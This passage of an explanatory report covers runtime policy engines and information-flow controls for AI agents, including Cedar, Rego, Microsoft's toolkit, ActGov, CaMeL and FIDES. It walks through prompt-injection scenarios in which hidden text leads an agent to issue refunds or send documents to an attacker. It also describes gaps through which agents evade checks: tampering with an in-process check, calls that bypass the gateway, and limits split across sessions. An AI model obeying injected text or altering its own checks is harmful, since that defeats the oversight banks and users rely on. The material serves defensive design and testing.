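In April, Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, a software library that developers add to the agent's own program. A firm can therefore use it with any cloud provider or none, but the check and the agent may run in the same process. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit provides no operating-system or hardware isolation, and recommends adding containers and network restrictions. Without these protections, an agent that can run code or edit files may be able to alter its own check, which would violate Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof.

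The toolkit accepts simple rules in a format called YAML, as well as Rego and Cedar policies. It checks the YAML rules first, in order of priority, and stops at the first match. It uses the other engines only if no YAML rule matches. A firm that combines formats could therefore easily allow an action it meant to forbid. For example, if a YAML rule allows refunds, the toolkit never evaluates a Cedar policy that forbids refunds to frozen accounts, whereas in Cedar alone the `forbid` policy would override any policy that permits the refund.

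The firm also needs to know which program evaluates its policies. If OPA isn't installed on a machine, the toolkit falls back on a simplified evaluator that handles common Rego patterns but lacks functions such as counting and text matching. Microsoft recommends this evaluator for development and testing.

Microsoft has since added the Agent Control Specification, which the toolkit's next version will adopt. The specification defines eight points at which software can check a policy, including before the model receives its prompt, before a tool runs, and before the tool's output goes back to the model. A policy can return allow, warn, deny or escalate.

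### Allow, ask or deny

The bank's rule for a $740 refund is to ask an employee, but Cedar can only allow or deny a request. Developers add a third answer, such as "escalate", in different places. *OpenKedge* (2026) keeps Cedar and marks certain policies as needing human review, and software around the engine turns the results of those policies into escalations. With the AI SDK, a Rego policy can return "requires-approval" directly, and the agent's run pauses until a person responds.

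Agentao puts each tool call through a sequence of checks that ends in allow, prompt or deny. It first rejects calls that its built-in safety checks flag as dangerous, then calls that would change something while the agent is in read-only mode, and then calls that match a ban for that particular run. It then applies the firm's own rules and those of the agent's current mode, stopping at the first match. If nothing matches, Agentao prompts a person only if the tool's description marks it as needing confirmation, and otherwise runs the call. So if a developer forgets to mark a new payment tool and no rule covers it, its calls run without confirmation. Jin and colleagues did not measure how often Agentao makes the right decision.

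*AgentWall* (2026) tested a similar three-answer system, which protects a user's own computer, on a short list of commands. In one case the system denied a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked about it. The error was on the safe side, but a user would experience it as a false denial. The list was also too short to show how the system would handle the much wider range of calls in real work.

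### How long a check takes

Evaluating a few rules takes very little time. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, timed Cedar and Rego on three sample applications. When they increased the number of users, groups, folders and documents in the file-sharing application from 5 of each to 50, the median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds for Cedar and from 76 to 676 microseconds for Rego. Averaged over all sizes, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, depending on the application.

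The comparison favours Cedar somewhat. The applications use nested groups, which Cedar handles directly and Rego has to compute. The researchers acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application computes the memberships beforehand. They also used versions from early 2024 and kept all the data in memory. But the difference hardly matters for an agent, because even Rego's median was under a millisecond. *AgentWall* measured an average of 0.2 milliseconds for its own checks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that its engine decides in a few microseconds, while an agent's action takes between roughly 100 milliseconds and several seconds, most of it spent on the model and the tool.

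Delays come from large sets of rules and from the route a request takes to the engine. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) timed an engine that reads its policies one after another, with the matching policy placed last. The median time was 0.06 milliseconds with 10 policies. With 5,000, the median was 17 milliseconds, and one request in twenty took 108 milliseconds or more. Cedar can avoid much of this delay by using an index to find the policies that could apply.

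The delay depends partly on the route a request takes. Microsoft reports that its toolkit evaluates a rule in less than 0.1 milliseconds, but that a message between agents on different machines takes 5–50 milliseconds, because the software also has to verify signatures and send the message over a network. Starting OPA as a command-line program for each check adds about 50–200 milliseconds. These figures all come from the systems' developers, and none includes the time a person takes to approve a request, which will be by far the longest wait for the bank.

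### Requests that never reach the enforcement point

A policy engine can't check a call that bypasses it. AWS notes that its policies apply to the tool traffic that passes through the gateway. If the bank's developers also gave the agent a direct connection to the payment system for testing and forgot to remove it, a $740 refund over that connection would go unchecked. The decision log would look normal because the refund would not appear in it. The surest remedy is for the payment system to accept refunds only with credentials that the gateway alone holds.

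Many agents discover their tools automatically from a server, so a supplier can add a tool after launch that the bank has written no rule for. In the AI SDK's basic setup, a call to that tool runs because no rule matches it. The SDK also has a wrapper for discovered tools that sends unmatched calls to a person by default. Cedar denies calls to the new tool until somebody permits them, unless the bank has already written a `permit` broad enough to cover them.

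A tool can also do more than its arguments indicate. If `issue_refund` credits the account and closes a disputed card, the engine checks only the refund. This problem is most severe for tools that run arbitrary commands, which need separate treatment.

### Facts that the agent supplies

The engine treats the context as true. Some of it comes from the bank's systems and some from the agent's own tool call, and a policy can mix the two without anyone noticing. In one AWS policy, for example, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't change, while the order size comes from the model.

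A policy can safely take a refund's amount from the model because the tool will pay exactly the amount that the engine checked. AWS's article also includes a policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, but that policy is less safe because it takes the order date from the tool call. If the model gets the date wrong, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection, the engine can allow a refund on an order that is too old. Cedar's analysis would not flag the policy, because its logic is sound.

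An example in Agentao has a more serious version of the same weakness. It lets an agent send a reply to a customer if the call includes a confidence of at least 0.9, and denies the call otherwise. The model supplies that number, so the host's authorisation depends on the model's judgement, although Jin and colleagues present the example as a separation between the two.

The remedy is to look up facts independently of the agent. In *OpenKedge*, the system derives the context itself. Similarly, the small programs that Reddy and colleagues added to their airline agent read the booking from the database rather than relying on the agent's description. For the bank, the tool call should identify the transaction, and the enforcement point should fetch its date, amount and account from the ledger. Each lookup adds some delay and another system that can fail.

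### When the engine fails

A system fails closed if it refuses requests when the check isn't working, and fails open if it lets them through. It can do either when the engine crashes, when no rule matches the request, or when nobody has loaded any rules. Firms often ask only about the crash, but the other two cases matter as much and are harder to notice.

| System | No rule matches | A rule or the engine fails | No policies loaded |
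|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | deny | skip the faulty policy and apply the rest | deny |
| AI SDK with OPA | run the call | deny | run the call, if the developer made the policy optional |
| Microsoft's toolkit | apply the default that the firm chose | deny | allow |

The AI SDK and Microsoft's toolkit both deny calls when the policy engine fails, but both can allow every call when the configuration is incomplete. In Microsoft's example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard shows the agent as "governed" even though every call goes through. Microsoft recommends its strict mode, which denies anything without an explicit rule, and offers a command for checking which policies the toolkit has loaded.

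Failing closed blocks legitimate requests too. If the engine goes down, no customer gets an automatic refund until it is back. The bank can pass refunds to employees in the meantime, which is slower but protects the money. A hospital has a harder choice, since an agent that can't fetch a patient's allergies may delay treatment. The hospital needs another way for staff to reach the record when the engine is down, and should log and review each use.

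New policies can also block legitimate work. The AI SDK's documentation warns that the first version of a policy almost always denies things its author did not mean to deny. Both the AI SDK and AWS therefore offer a mode in which the engine evaluates and logs each request but blocks nothing. In this mode the agent is unprotected, so the bank should keep its old controls in place until it turns enforcement on.

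### A permitted action for the wrong reason

Suppose a customer asks for a $400 refund and attaches a document with hidden text that convinces the agent a hotel overcharged her. The refund is under the limit and goes to an open account, so the engine allows it. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit does not detect invented content in a call to an allowed tool, or a prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning. Any engine that checks only the action has the same weakness.

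The limit still caps the loss on that refund at $500, however badly the agent has gone wrong, but it does not limit the total lost across many such refunds.

The engine can check some reasons for a refund against the bank's records. A double charge leaves two matching transactions in the ledger, so a policy can require them before it permits the refund. But the engine can't look up whether a hotel room was dirty. For refunds that depend on such judgements, the bank has to either set a limit low enough that it can afford the mistakes or have a person decide.

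### What the decision log proves

A good log entry contains the request, the answer, the time and the version of the policies. Cedar also returns the policies that determined its answer, so the entry can include them. The entry for a refund to a frozen account would list the `forbid` policy, but the entry for the $740 refund would list none, because the engine denied that request only because no `permit` policy applied. Auditors will therefore not find a policy listed for every denial.

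If nobody has altered the log, it proves that a particular request reached the engine and received a particular answer. The auditor can also check that the answer was right by running the same request through the same policies, which must give the same result because Cedar is deterministic. This works only if the bank also kept the data that the engine used, such as whether the account was frozen last March, because today's record may be different.

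If the engine was only logging decisions when it marked a refund "deny", the refund still went through. An auditor therefore needs a record of both the policy's decision and what the software did with it, and the AI SDK provides both. An "allow" entry does not prove that the refund succeeded, either. Microsoft notes that its log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but does not verify the result. Agentao's design requires a record of the decision, the start of the tool's work, and its completion or failure, but the record of completion still depends on what the tool reports.

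The log can also be missing entries. The AI SDK sends its records without waiting for confirmation, so a broken logging system can't hold up the agent, but the agent could then issue refunds that are never logged. The documentation also describes making the decision wait for the log, which suits a bank better if it has to account for every payment. More fundamentally, the log omits calls that never reached the enforcement point.

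An auditor can find both kinds of gap by comparing the payment system's ledger with the decision log. Every refund in the ledger should match an "allow" entry in the log with the same amount and account. If a refund has no matching entry, either the log lost the entry or the money left by a route nobody was checking. The comparison won't reveal refunds that the engine allowed because of a false date, since their entries will match. To find those, the auditor has to sample refunds and compare the facts in each request with the original records.

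## Turning written rules into policy code

Many of the rules a bank wants its agent to follow are already in its employee handbook. Suppose the handbook lets staff refund a reasonable amount, up to $500, to the customer's own account within 90 days of the charge, unless the request looks suspicious. It also tells them to act in the customer's interest. An experienced employee can apply all of this, but a policy engine only compares values, so someone has to replace each phrase with a test a program can run.

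| Phrase in the handbook | Possible test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| up to $500 | amount ≤ 500 | nothing, if the tool counts in dollars |
| the customer's own account | the owner in the ledger is the customer who logged in | joint accounts, unless the test allows for them |
| within 90 days | the charge in the ledger is at most 90 days old | nothing, once the bank has chosen between the purchase date and the posting date |
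| reasonable | a fixed limit | small refunds that are unreasonable and large ones that are fine |
| suspicious | a list of signs, such as an account added today | fraud that shows none of those signs |
| in the customer's interest | none | the whole rule |

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* lists "when the amount is reasonable" as a bad condition for a transfer and suggests "less than $10,000" instead. A policy engine can test the new condition, but it is a different rule. The dollar limit allows a $9,000 transfer to a fraudster and blocks an $11,000 deposit on a house.

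To apply the word "suspicious", the bank could have a fraud model score each request and refuse those above a threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a rule against Social Security numbers in dispute descriptions. The rule gives no confidence level, so the translation uses a default of 0.2, and a compliance officer who never reads the code would not know about the default.

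In AWS's view, a rule about the customer's interest sets no condition on any action and belongs in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training. It therefore remains guidance that the model may or may not follow.

Some rules look precise but can't become policies. Dogwood, the language described in the AWS article, adds conditions on earlier events to Cedar (InfoQ, 2026). It can't express a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, because it has no calendar. It can't enforce a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions, because the engine has access to only one session at a time. It also can't remove a Social Security number from a note, because the engine can refuse a call but doesn't edit it. The bank needs a different control for each of these.

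### Small words that change a policy

One of AWS's example rules blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The rule doesn't specify whether failed transfers count, and its translation into policy code counts every attempt. So if a $30,000 transfer fails due to a technical fault, the policy blocks a retry because the two attempts add up to $60,000. AWS calls this the safer reading for a cap. It is safer for the bank's money, but it results in a false denial for the customer.

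Rules containing the word "only" also need care in translation. AWS's example document allows refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500, and the translation is a `permit` with those two conditions. But a request needs just one applicable `permit`, so if another team later writes a `permit` for refunds without the time limit, the agent can issue refunds at midnight. A `forbid` on refunds outside business hours would prevent this, and AWS's guide recommends `forbid` for restrictions that nothing should override.

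### Drafting by hand or with a model

Writing policies by hand works for a short list of rules but takes too long for a large handbook. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes earlier work in which researchers wrote 88 rules for a medical-records agent and hand-coded 23 of them.

People also make mistakes in policy code. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 public software projects that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA. Depending on the language, between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed the official validator. The study included projects with as few as five stars and copies on GitHub, so banks may do better.

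AWS's authoring service uses a model to split a document into single rules, set aside those that the policy language can't express, and translate the rest. A validator then checks that each policy is well-formed and refers only to tools and fields that exist, and the service sends any errors back to the model for another try. The author receives each policy next to its source sentence, along with a list of the rules set aside. That list deserves as much attention as the policies, because the engine won't enforce the rules on it.

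### Errors in policies that models write

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave Claude 372 written access rules to translate into Rego. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the rules became code that compiled and passed a style check and two kinds of test. A pipeline that first extracted who may do what, and under which conditions, raised this to 50.3%. Most of the difference came from rules for which the single prompt produced no code. On the 77 rules that both methods translated, the success rate was 74.0% with the single prompt and 90.9% with the pipeline.

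A policy that compiles but allows too much is harder to notice than a missing one. Among the single-prompt policies, five of eight prohibitions had no working rule to enforce them, and three of five policies about users' own records never checked who owned the record, though these samples are tiny. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also describe translations in which "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse. At the bank, if a translation dropped the ban on refunds to frozen accounts, the policy that permits refunds of up to $500 would apply to those accounts too.

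Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *AutoCedar*. For each of 200 written requirements, a solver compared a model's Cedar policy with a reference policy over every possible request. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policies directly from the text, 132 (66%) matched the reference. When the same model used the AutoCedar method, in which a reviewer approves small pieces of the specification before the model writes the policy, 178 (89%) matched.

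AutoCedar failed to finish three of the other cases and got 19 wrong. In 16 of the 19, the policy allowed requests that it should have denied, which at runtime would be missed violations. Two policies denied requests that they should have allowed, and one had both faults. A bank would probably see more errors, since the test requirements were more explicit than real documents.

Vatsa and colleagues also ran a test with 316 access requests drawn from the requirements of a healthcare system, a course-registration system and a conference-management system. Here the model had to define the users, records and actions as well as write the policy. Working directly, it produced definitions that could express 253 of the requests, and its policies decided only 109 of those correctly. AutoCedar's definitions could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The main evaluation did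 not use human reviewers, so it is unclear how well busy compliance staff would do at approving the pieces.

Stronger models make fewer of these errors. Vatsa and colleagues cite a study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) in which models had to reconstruct existing policies. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, while other models did so 45.8% of the time.

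Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare because a rule can have several correct translations. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the same output matched the reference exactly for 30–64% of sentences but preserved the meaning of 95.7%.

### Policies derived from the task

A handbook covers every task the agent might do, so its permissions are broad. Another approach, which Progent also takes, is to work out what the current task requires and allow only that. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, combine such permissions with general security rules. Their policies have three layers, which for the refund agent might look like this:

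- Task permissions list the tools and resources that the task needs. A request to refund a double charge would allow the agent to read transactions and issue a refund, but not to transfer money to another bank.
- Hard invariants apply to every task. One could forbid any payment to an account number that came from an untrusted email.
- Procedural obligations set a condition for uncertain cases. If it is unclear which charge the customer means, the agent might need approval before it refunds anything.

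Before launch, a model drafts the policies from tool descriptions, records of normal tasks and examples of successful attacks. The Z3 solver then searches for a situation in which the policies would return a decision that breaks a stated safety property. If Z3 finds one, the model revises the draft. If none exists, an administrator reviews the policies and freezes them.

At runtime, ActGov turns each proposed call into a short record with a fixed set of possible values. Ordinary code fills in what it can, such as whether the task permits the tool. A model fills in the values that depend on reading text, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an email. Fixed rules, rather than the model, then allow or deny the call. The model can still cause a wrong decision by recording the wrong source for an account number, and Z3 can't detect that error because it analyzes only the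 records.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of simulated office, banking and other tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent. The completion rates come from runs without an attack.

| Test and defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 87.8% | 6.1% |
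| AgentDojo, ActGov | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, ActGov with policies from AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, no defence | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, ActGov with policies from AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but on AgentDyn the agent completed about a fifth fewer tasks than it did without ActGov. The drop varied by model, and there was none with Qwen3.6-flash. When the policies came from the other test, the agent could do very little. Similarly, a bank that gave its refund agent a new kind of work without updating the policies might lose no money but turn away many customers.

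Humans also reviewed these policies. In a separate experiment on AgentDyn, Zhang and colleagues left out human review, and the agent completed 28.3% to 53.3% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the policies. The drafting models also had half as many rounds and less training data, so the lack of human review may explain only part of the drop.

ActGov assumes that the user is honest and that attacks come through other material. This assumption suits an employee's assistant better than the refund agent, because a customer requesting a refund may be committing fraud. The bank would have to base the task permissions on its own records as well as on the customer's request.

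### Complete rules matter more than their form

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of expressing the same policy: logic rules, a hand-written Python heuristic, and a prompt that gave the full policy to the model gpt-oss-120b. All three received the same facts about the tools and the task. Each classified all 20 scenarios correctly, including eight with several steps, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service.

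Ravindran and Deochake caution that their scenario catalogue is small and that they designed it together with the rules. The perfect scores therefore show that all three versions implement the specification, but not how they would handle cases nobody had anticipated.

Removing parts of the specification while keeping the facts the same produced the more useful result. Without the explicit rules and the list of risky combinations, the model made four false denials and missed one violation. Without its rules about combinations, the Python program missed four violations, and a further simplified version missed six and made two false denials. Logic rules give the bank repeatable decisions that an auditor can trace, but a missing rule does as much damage in code as in a prompt.

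The logic rules also made mistakes in a separate test that screened 16 tools for admission before any agent used them. With the most detailed evidence, they rejected seven of the eight malicious tools and two of the eight harmless ones. The Python program rejected all eight malicious tools but also five of the harmless ones.

### Checking a policy before use

The simplest check is a unit test, which pairs a request with the expected answer. For the refund limit, a tester would try $500 and $500.01, a frozen account, and an account that belongs to someone else. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy generate the expected answers from the same extracted rule as the policy, so if the model extracts that rule incorrectly, the policy can be wrong and still pass. They plan to generate the two separately.

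Mostofa and colleagues used different models to write the policies and the tests. The policies gave the expected answer most often in OpenFGA (98.2–99.6% of tests), less often in Cedar (82.0–86.5%) and least often in Rego (76.3–80.2%). Some of the disagreements came from faulty tests, since human reviewers confirmed only 91.5–96.9% of a sample of 390. A policy that passes its tests may still be wrong, because both models read the same code and documentation and may misunderstand them in the same way.

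A team can check its policy tests by deliberately adding errors to a correct policy to see how many the tests catch. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* reports that the five tests of an earlier system, Text2NGAC, caught only 9.2% of the errors its developers added in this way.

Replay tests new policies on real, recorded tool calls instead of invented ones to see what the policies would have blocked. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* did this with 300 recorded runs of a medical-records agent. The policies would have blocked 91 runs, including all 89 in which the agent tried to write to a record. The paper treats a high block rate as evidence that the policies cover more of the 88 rules, but it did not measure how many of the blocked changes a doctor wanted.

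Two rules blocked the most calls. One required the agent to restate which patient it was dealing with before changing a record, and the other required confirmation. A live agent might have asked for confirmation after the first refusal and then succeeded, which a replay of old runs can't show. The paper warns that if policies are too strict, developers may turn the protection off altogether.

A solver can check a policy against every possible request rather than a sample. AWS gives an example of a policy that permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it never applies. Another permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it always applies. In a third example, a `permit` for Gold customers' refunds below $100 has no effect because a `forbid` blocks all their refunds below $500.

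The solver can find these faults without being given the bank's requirements, but someone has to state a specific requirement formally before the solver can check it. AutoCedar uses two bounds: a floor *F*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling *C*, the requests that it may allow. If *P* is the set of requests that the policy actually allows, the solver checks that *F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *C*.

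For the refund agent, *F* could contain refunds of up to $100 to the customer's own open account, and *C* could contain refunds of up to $500 to such accounts. The author decides whether to allow requests that fall between the two. If a draft allows a $600 refund, the solver returns an example of such a request, and AutoCedar prompts the model to tighten the policy. If the draft refuses a $90 refund to the customer's own open account, AutoCedar prompts the model to loosen it.

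Models are very good at writing policies that meet bounds someone else has set. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in a benchmark that supplied the bounds. In the 200-case test, AutoCedar had to work out the bounds from the text, and it got 19 policies wrong. All 19 passed every check because the bounds were wrong too.

The same problem limits what a proof can show about legal compliance. A solver can prove that a hospital's policies never let the booking agent read test results, but not that the four fields the agent may read are the "minimum necessary" under HIPAA, because the hospital made that judgement before anyone wrote the policy. The hospital can't use the proof to defend that judgement if a regulator disagrees with it.

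The hospital will also need to find the affected code when the law or its own reading of the law changes. AutoCedar records which pieces of the specification came from each sentence of the requirements. When a reviewer corrects one piece, only the related sentences go back to the model and the reviewer, and the solver then checks the whole new policy.

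## Policies that track sequences of actions and flows of data

A single $9,800 refund from the bank's refund agent would need an employee's approval, but a customer could request the same sum as twenty refunds of $490, each under the $500 limit. A stateless policy engine would allow all twenty because it keeps no record of earlier requests.

Some sequences are harmful because of where they send data. An agent may need to read a customer's file and to email a supplier, but it shouldn't email the supplier what it read in the file. Each request looks fine alone, so the bank has to track where data has gone to stop the email, just as it has to keep a running total to stop the refunds.

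### Counters and cumulative limits

A counter limits how many times an agent may take an action, and a cumulative limit caps the total amount. Suppose the bank allows each customer $2,000 in automatic refunds per day. Four refunds of $490 come to $1,960, and the engine denies a fifth because it would bring the total to $2,450. This reduces the most the customer can extract that day from $9,800 to $1,960.

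AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. One policy forbids a fourth transfer within five minutes. Another forbids a transfer that would bring the total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more, so if an agent requests three transfers of 1,000 in that time, the engine denies the third. Dogwood can also link a request to a particular earlier event. For example, a policy can permit transfers only to accounts that the agent looked up within the past hour, which stops it from paying an account number it has made up.

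Like all Dogwood rules, these limits cover only one session. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's ID, and each new session starts from zero. AWS therefore warns that a cap on calls is not a security control against a determined caller. If the bank's software opened a new session for every chat, a customer could collect $490 in each of twenty chats. AWS's *Temporal policies* also gives a maximum window of 24 hours, which rules out a weekly cap. Adding or changing such a policy ends any open sessions, and new ones begin with an empty history.

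For refunds, the enforcement point can instead take the total from the payment system's ledger, which includes refunds from every session. The software has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, two refunds that arrive together could both pass because neither is in the ledger yet.

The bank also has to decide whose refunds to add up. A limit on each customer's total misses a fraudster with twenty accounts. A limit on the agent's total would catch that, but it would also block legitimate refunds on a day when a hotel chain double-charges thousands of guests.

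### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to violate the policy. A policy engine with an enforcement point is one such mechanism.

Let σ be a run, meaning a sequence of steps that may be finite or endless, let τ be a finite run, and let P(σ) mean that σ complies with the policy. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

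1. The policy judges each run by itself. A set of runs Π complies if P(σ) holds for every σ in Π.
2. Later steps can't undo a violation. If P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then for some number *i*, the first *i* steps of σ already violate the policy.

A monitor can enforce only policies whose violation can be detected at a definite point in the run. Computer scientists call these policies safety properties.

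The $2,000 cap qualifies because one particular refund takes the total over the limit. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read and blocks every send after it.

A monitor can't enforce a rule that every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one. The refund could always still come, so the rule is never definitely broken at any step. A ten-day deadline would create such a step, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it because, as Schneider notes, a monitor can't stop time from passing. The bank can therefore use a monitor to block improper refunds, but it needs another way to find customers who are still waiting, such as a daily list of overdue cases.

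Schneider's monitor ends the run, whereas an agent usually receives a refusal and carries on. Schneider also considered letting the run continue after a refusal and found that this would not extend the set of enforceable policies. A monitor that could issue the overdue refund itself could enforce more policies, but someone would then have to check the monitor's payments too.

Preventing leaks is harder because it fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a loan applicant's credit score and then writes, "Your application is under review." This message reveals nothing about the score if the agent sends it to every applicant, but a lot if the agent sends it only to those with low scores. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the agent would have done with a different score, which a monitor can't observe in a single run. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as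 Schneider's ban on sending after reading, that also blocks some harmless messages.

### Labels and the join operation

Information flow control is less drastic than banning all sending. It labels each piece of data by sensitivity or trust and carries those labels over to anything made from it. The labels have an order, written ⊑. Public ⊑ Sensitive means sensitive data is at least as restricted as public data. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive.

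*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives an example with three commands in which an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but not a sensitive list of the company's servers.

1. The agent uploads the report. The report is public, so the monitor allows this.
2. The agent copies the server list into the report. Nothing has left the company, so the monitor allows this too, but it changes the report's label to Sensitive.
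3. The agent uploads the report again. The command is identical to the one in step 1, but the monitor denies it because the report is now sensitive.

A stateless engine can't distinguish the two uploads, so it must either allow the upload of the server list or block the harmless report. Labels also work if the agent copies the list through several temporary files, because each copy inherits the label. Sistla and colleagues show that Dogwood, which keeps a log of events rather than labels, needs an extra rule for each additional copy in the chain. A single broad rule could cover every copy, but it would also block uploads of unrelated public files.

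A label can also list the people who may read the data, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain. The join is then the set of people who may read both items. Suppose the refund agent opens the account of the wrong John Smith before it finds the right one:

{Smith 1, staff} ⊔ {Smith 2, staff} = {staff}

Only staff may now read what the agent writes, so the system blocks the agent's email to either customer. The block prevents a leak if the agent has mixed up the two accounts, but it is a false denial if the email contains only the recipient's own data.

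Other labels record whether data is trusted, and anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is labelled untrusted. Costa and colleagues use these labels in a rule that permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it was trusted. The rule protects against prompt injection without having to detect it. Once the agent has read an email from a stranger, it can't make a payment, whether or not the email contains hidden instructions.

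A language model's output may depend on anything in its prompt, so to be safe, the system gives each tool call the join of the labels of everything the model has read. As the prompt grows, the agent can do less and less of its work, a problem known as label creep. Some systems accept this. *ActPlane* (2026), which labels files, processes and network connections in the operating system, never removes labels, so that it never loses track of where data came from.

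Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated agent systems in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* and found that the loss of usefulness depended heavily on the system's layout. Rank correlations between some layout features and this loss reached 0.96 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect match. System size and tool allocation also strongly affected how labels spread.

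The other remedy is declassification, which means deliberately giving data a less restrictive label. A hospital might do this after removing the names from a set of records. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a policy must authorise any declassification and that the runtime checks must still apply. If an agent could relabel data as it liked, the labels would offer no protection.

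### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, reduce label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Both build on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, and the privileged model refers to them by name without seeing their contents.

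*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in this proposal. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. Instructions hidden in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but they can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document there.

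CaMeL addresses this by tracking the origin of each value:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before it sees any outside data.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. If a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends the system, explains that these tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name.
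4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags. Bob's address came from the notes, so if it is not already a trusted address, the system can ask the user before sending anything.

If a bank employee asks a CaMeL assistant to pay the invoice in the latest email, hidden text in the email can't add a second payment to the program. The text can still change the account number, but the number is tagged as coming from an email, so a policy can block the payment or send it for approval.

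CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which Zhang and colleagues later tested ActGov. But they said prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because users have to specify and maintain the security policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make a plan hard to analyse before it runs.

FIDES lets the model choose one step at a time, and hides only data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. When the agent fetches its emails, for example, the model receives the trusted fields and a variable name in place of each untrusted one. It can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them. It can also read the contents itself, but then the whole conversation takes on their label.

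FIDES can also restrict the form of the isolated model's answer. If the task is to create a calendar event for any meeting requested in the latest emails, the main model first needs to know only whether they contain a request. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so the policy can accept it where it would reject free text. A malicious email could still make the answer wrong. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

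The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was real. The next table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

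| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks. Many travel tools are allowed to act on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks, so the checks did not limit the ordinary agent there. GPT-4o also had trouble using FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

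A better model can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule against acting on untrusted text is meant to prevent. A bank could label such a file as trusted if only authorised employees can edit it. For a letter uploaded by a customer, the bank would have to accept the lost automation.

FIDES also doesn't stop every leak. It tracks data the agent passes between tools, but the agent's choice of action can reveal confidential information too. If an agent books a meeting only with clients whose balance exceeds $1 million, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about their balances. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

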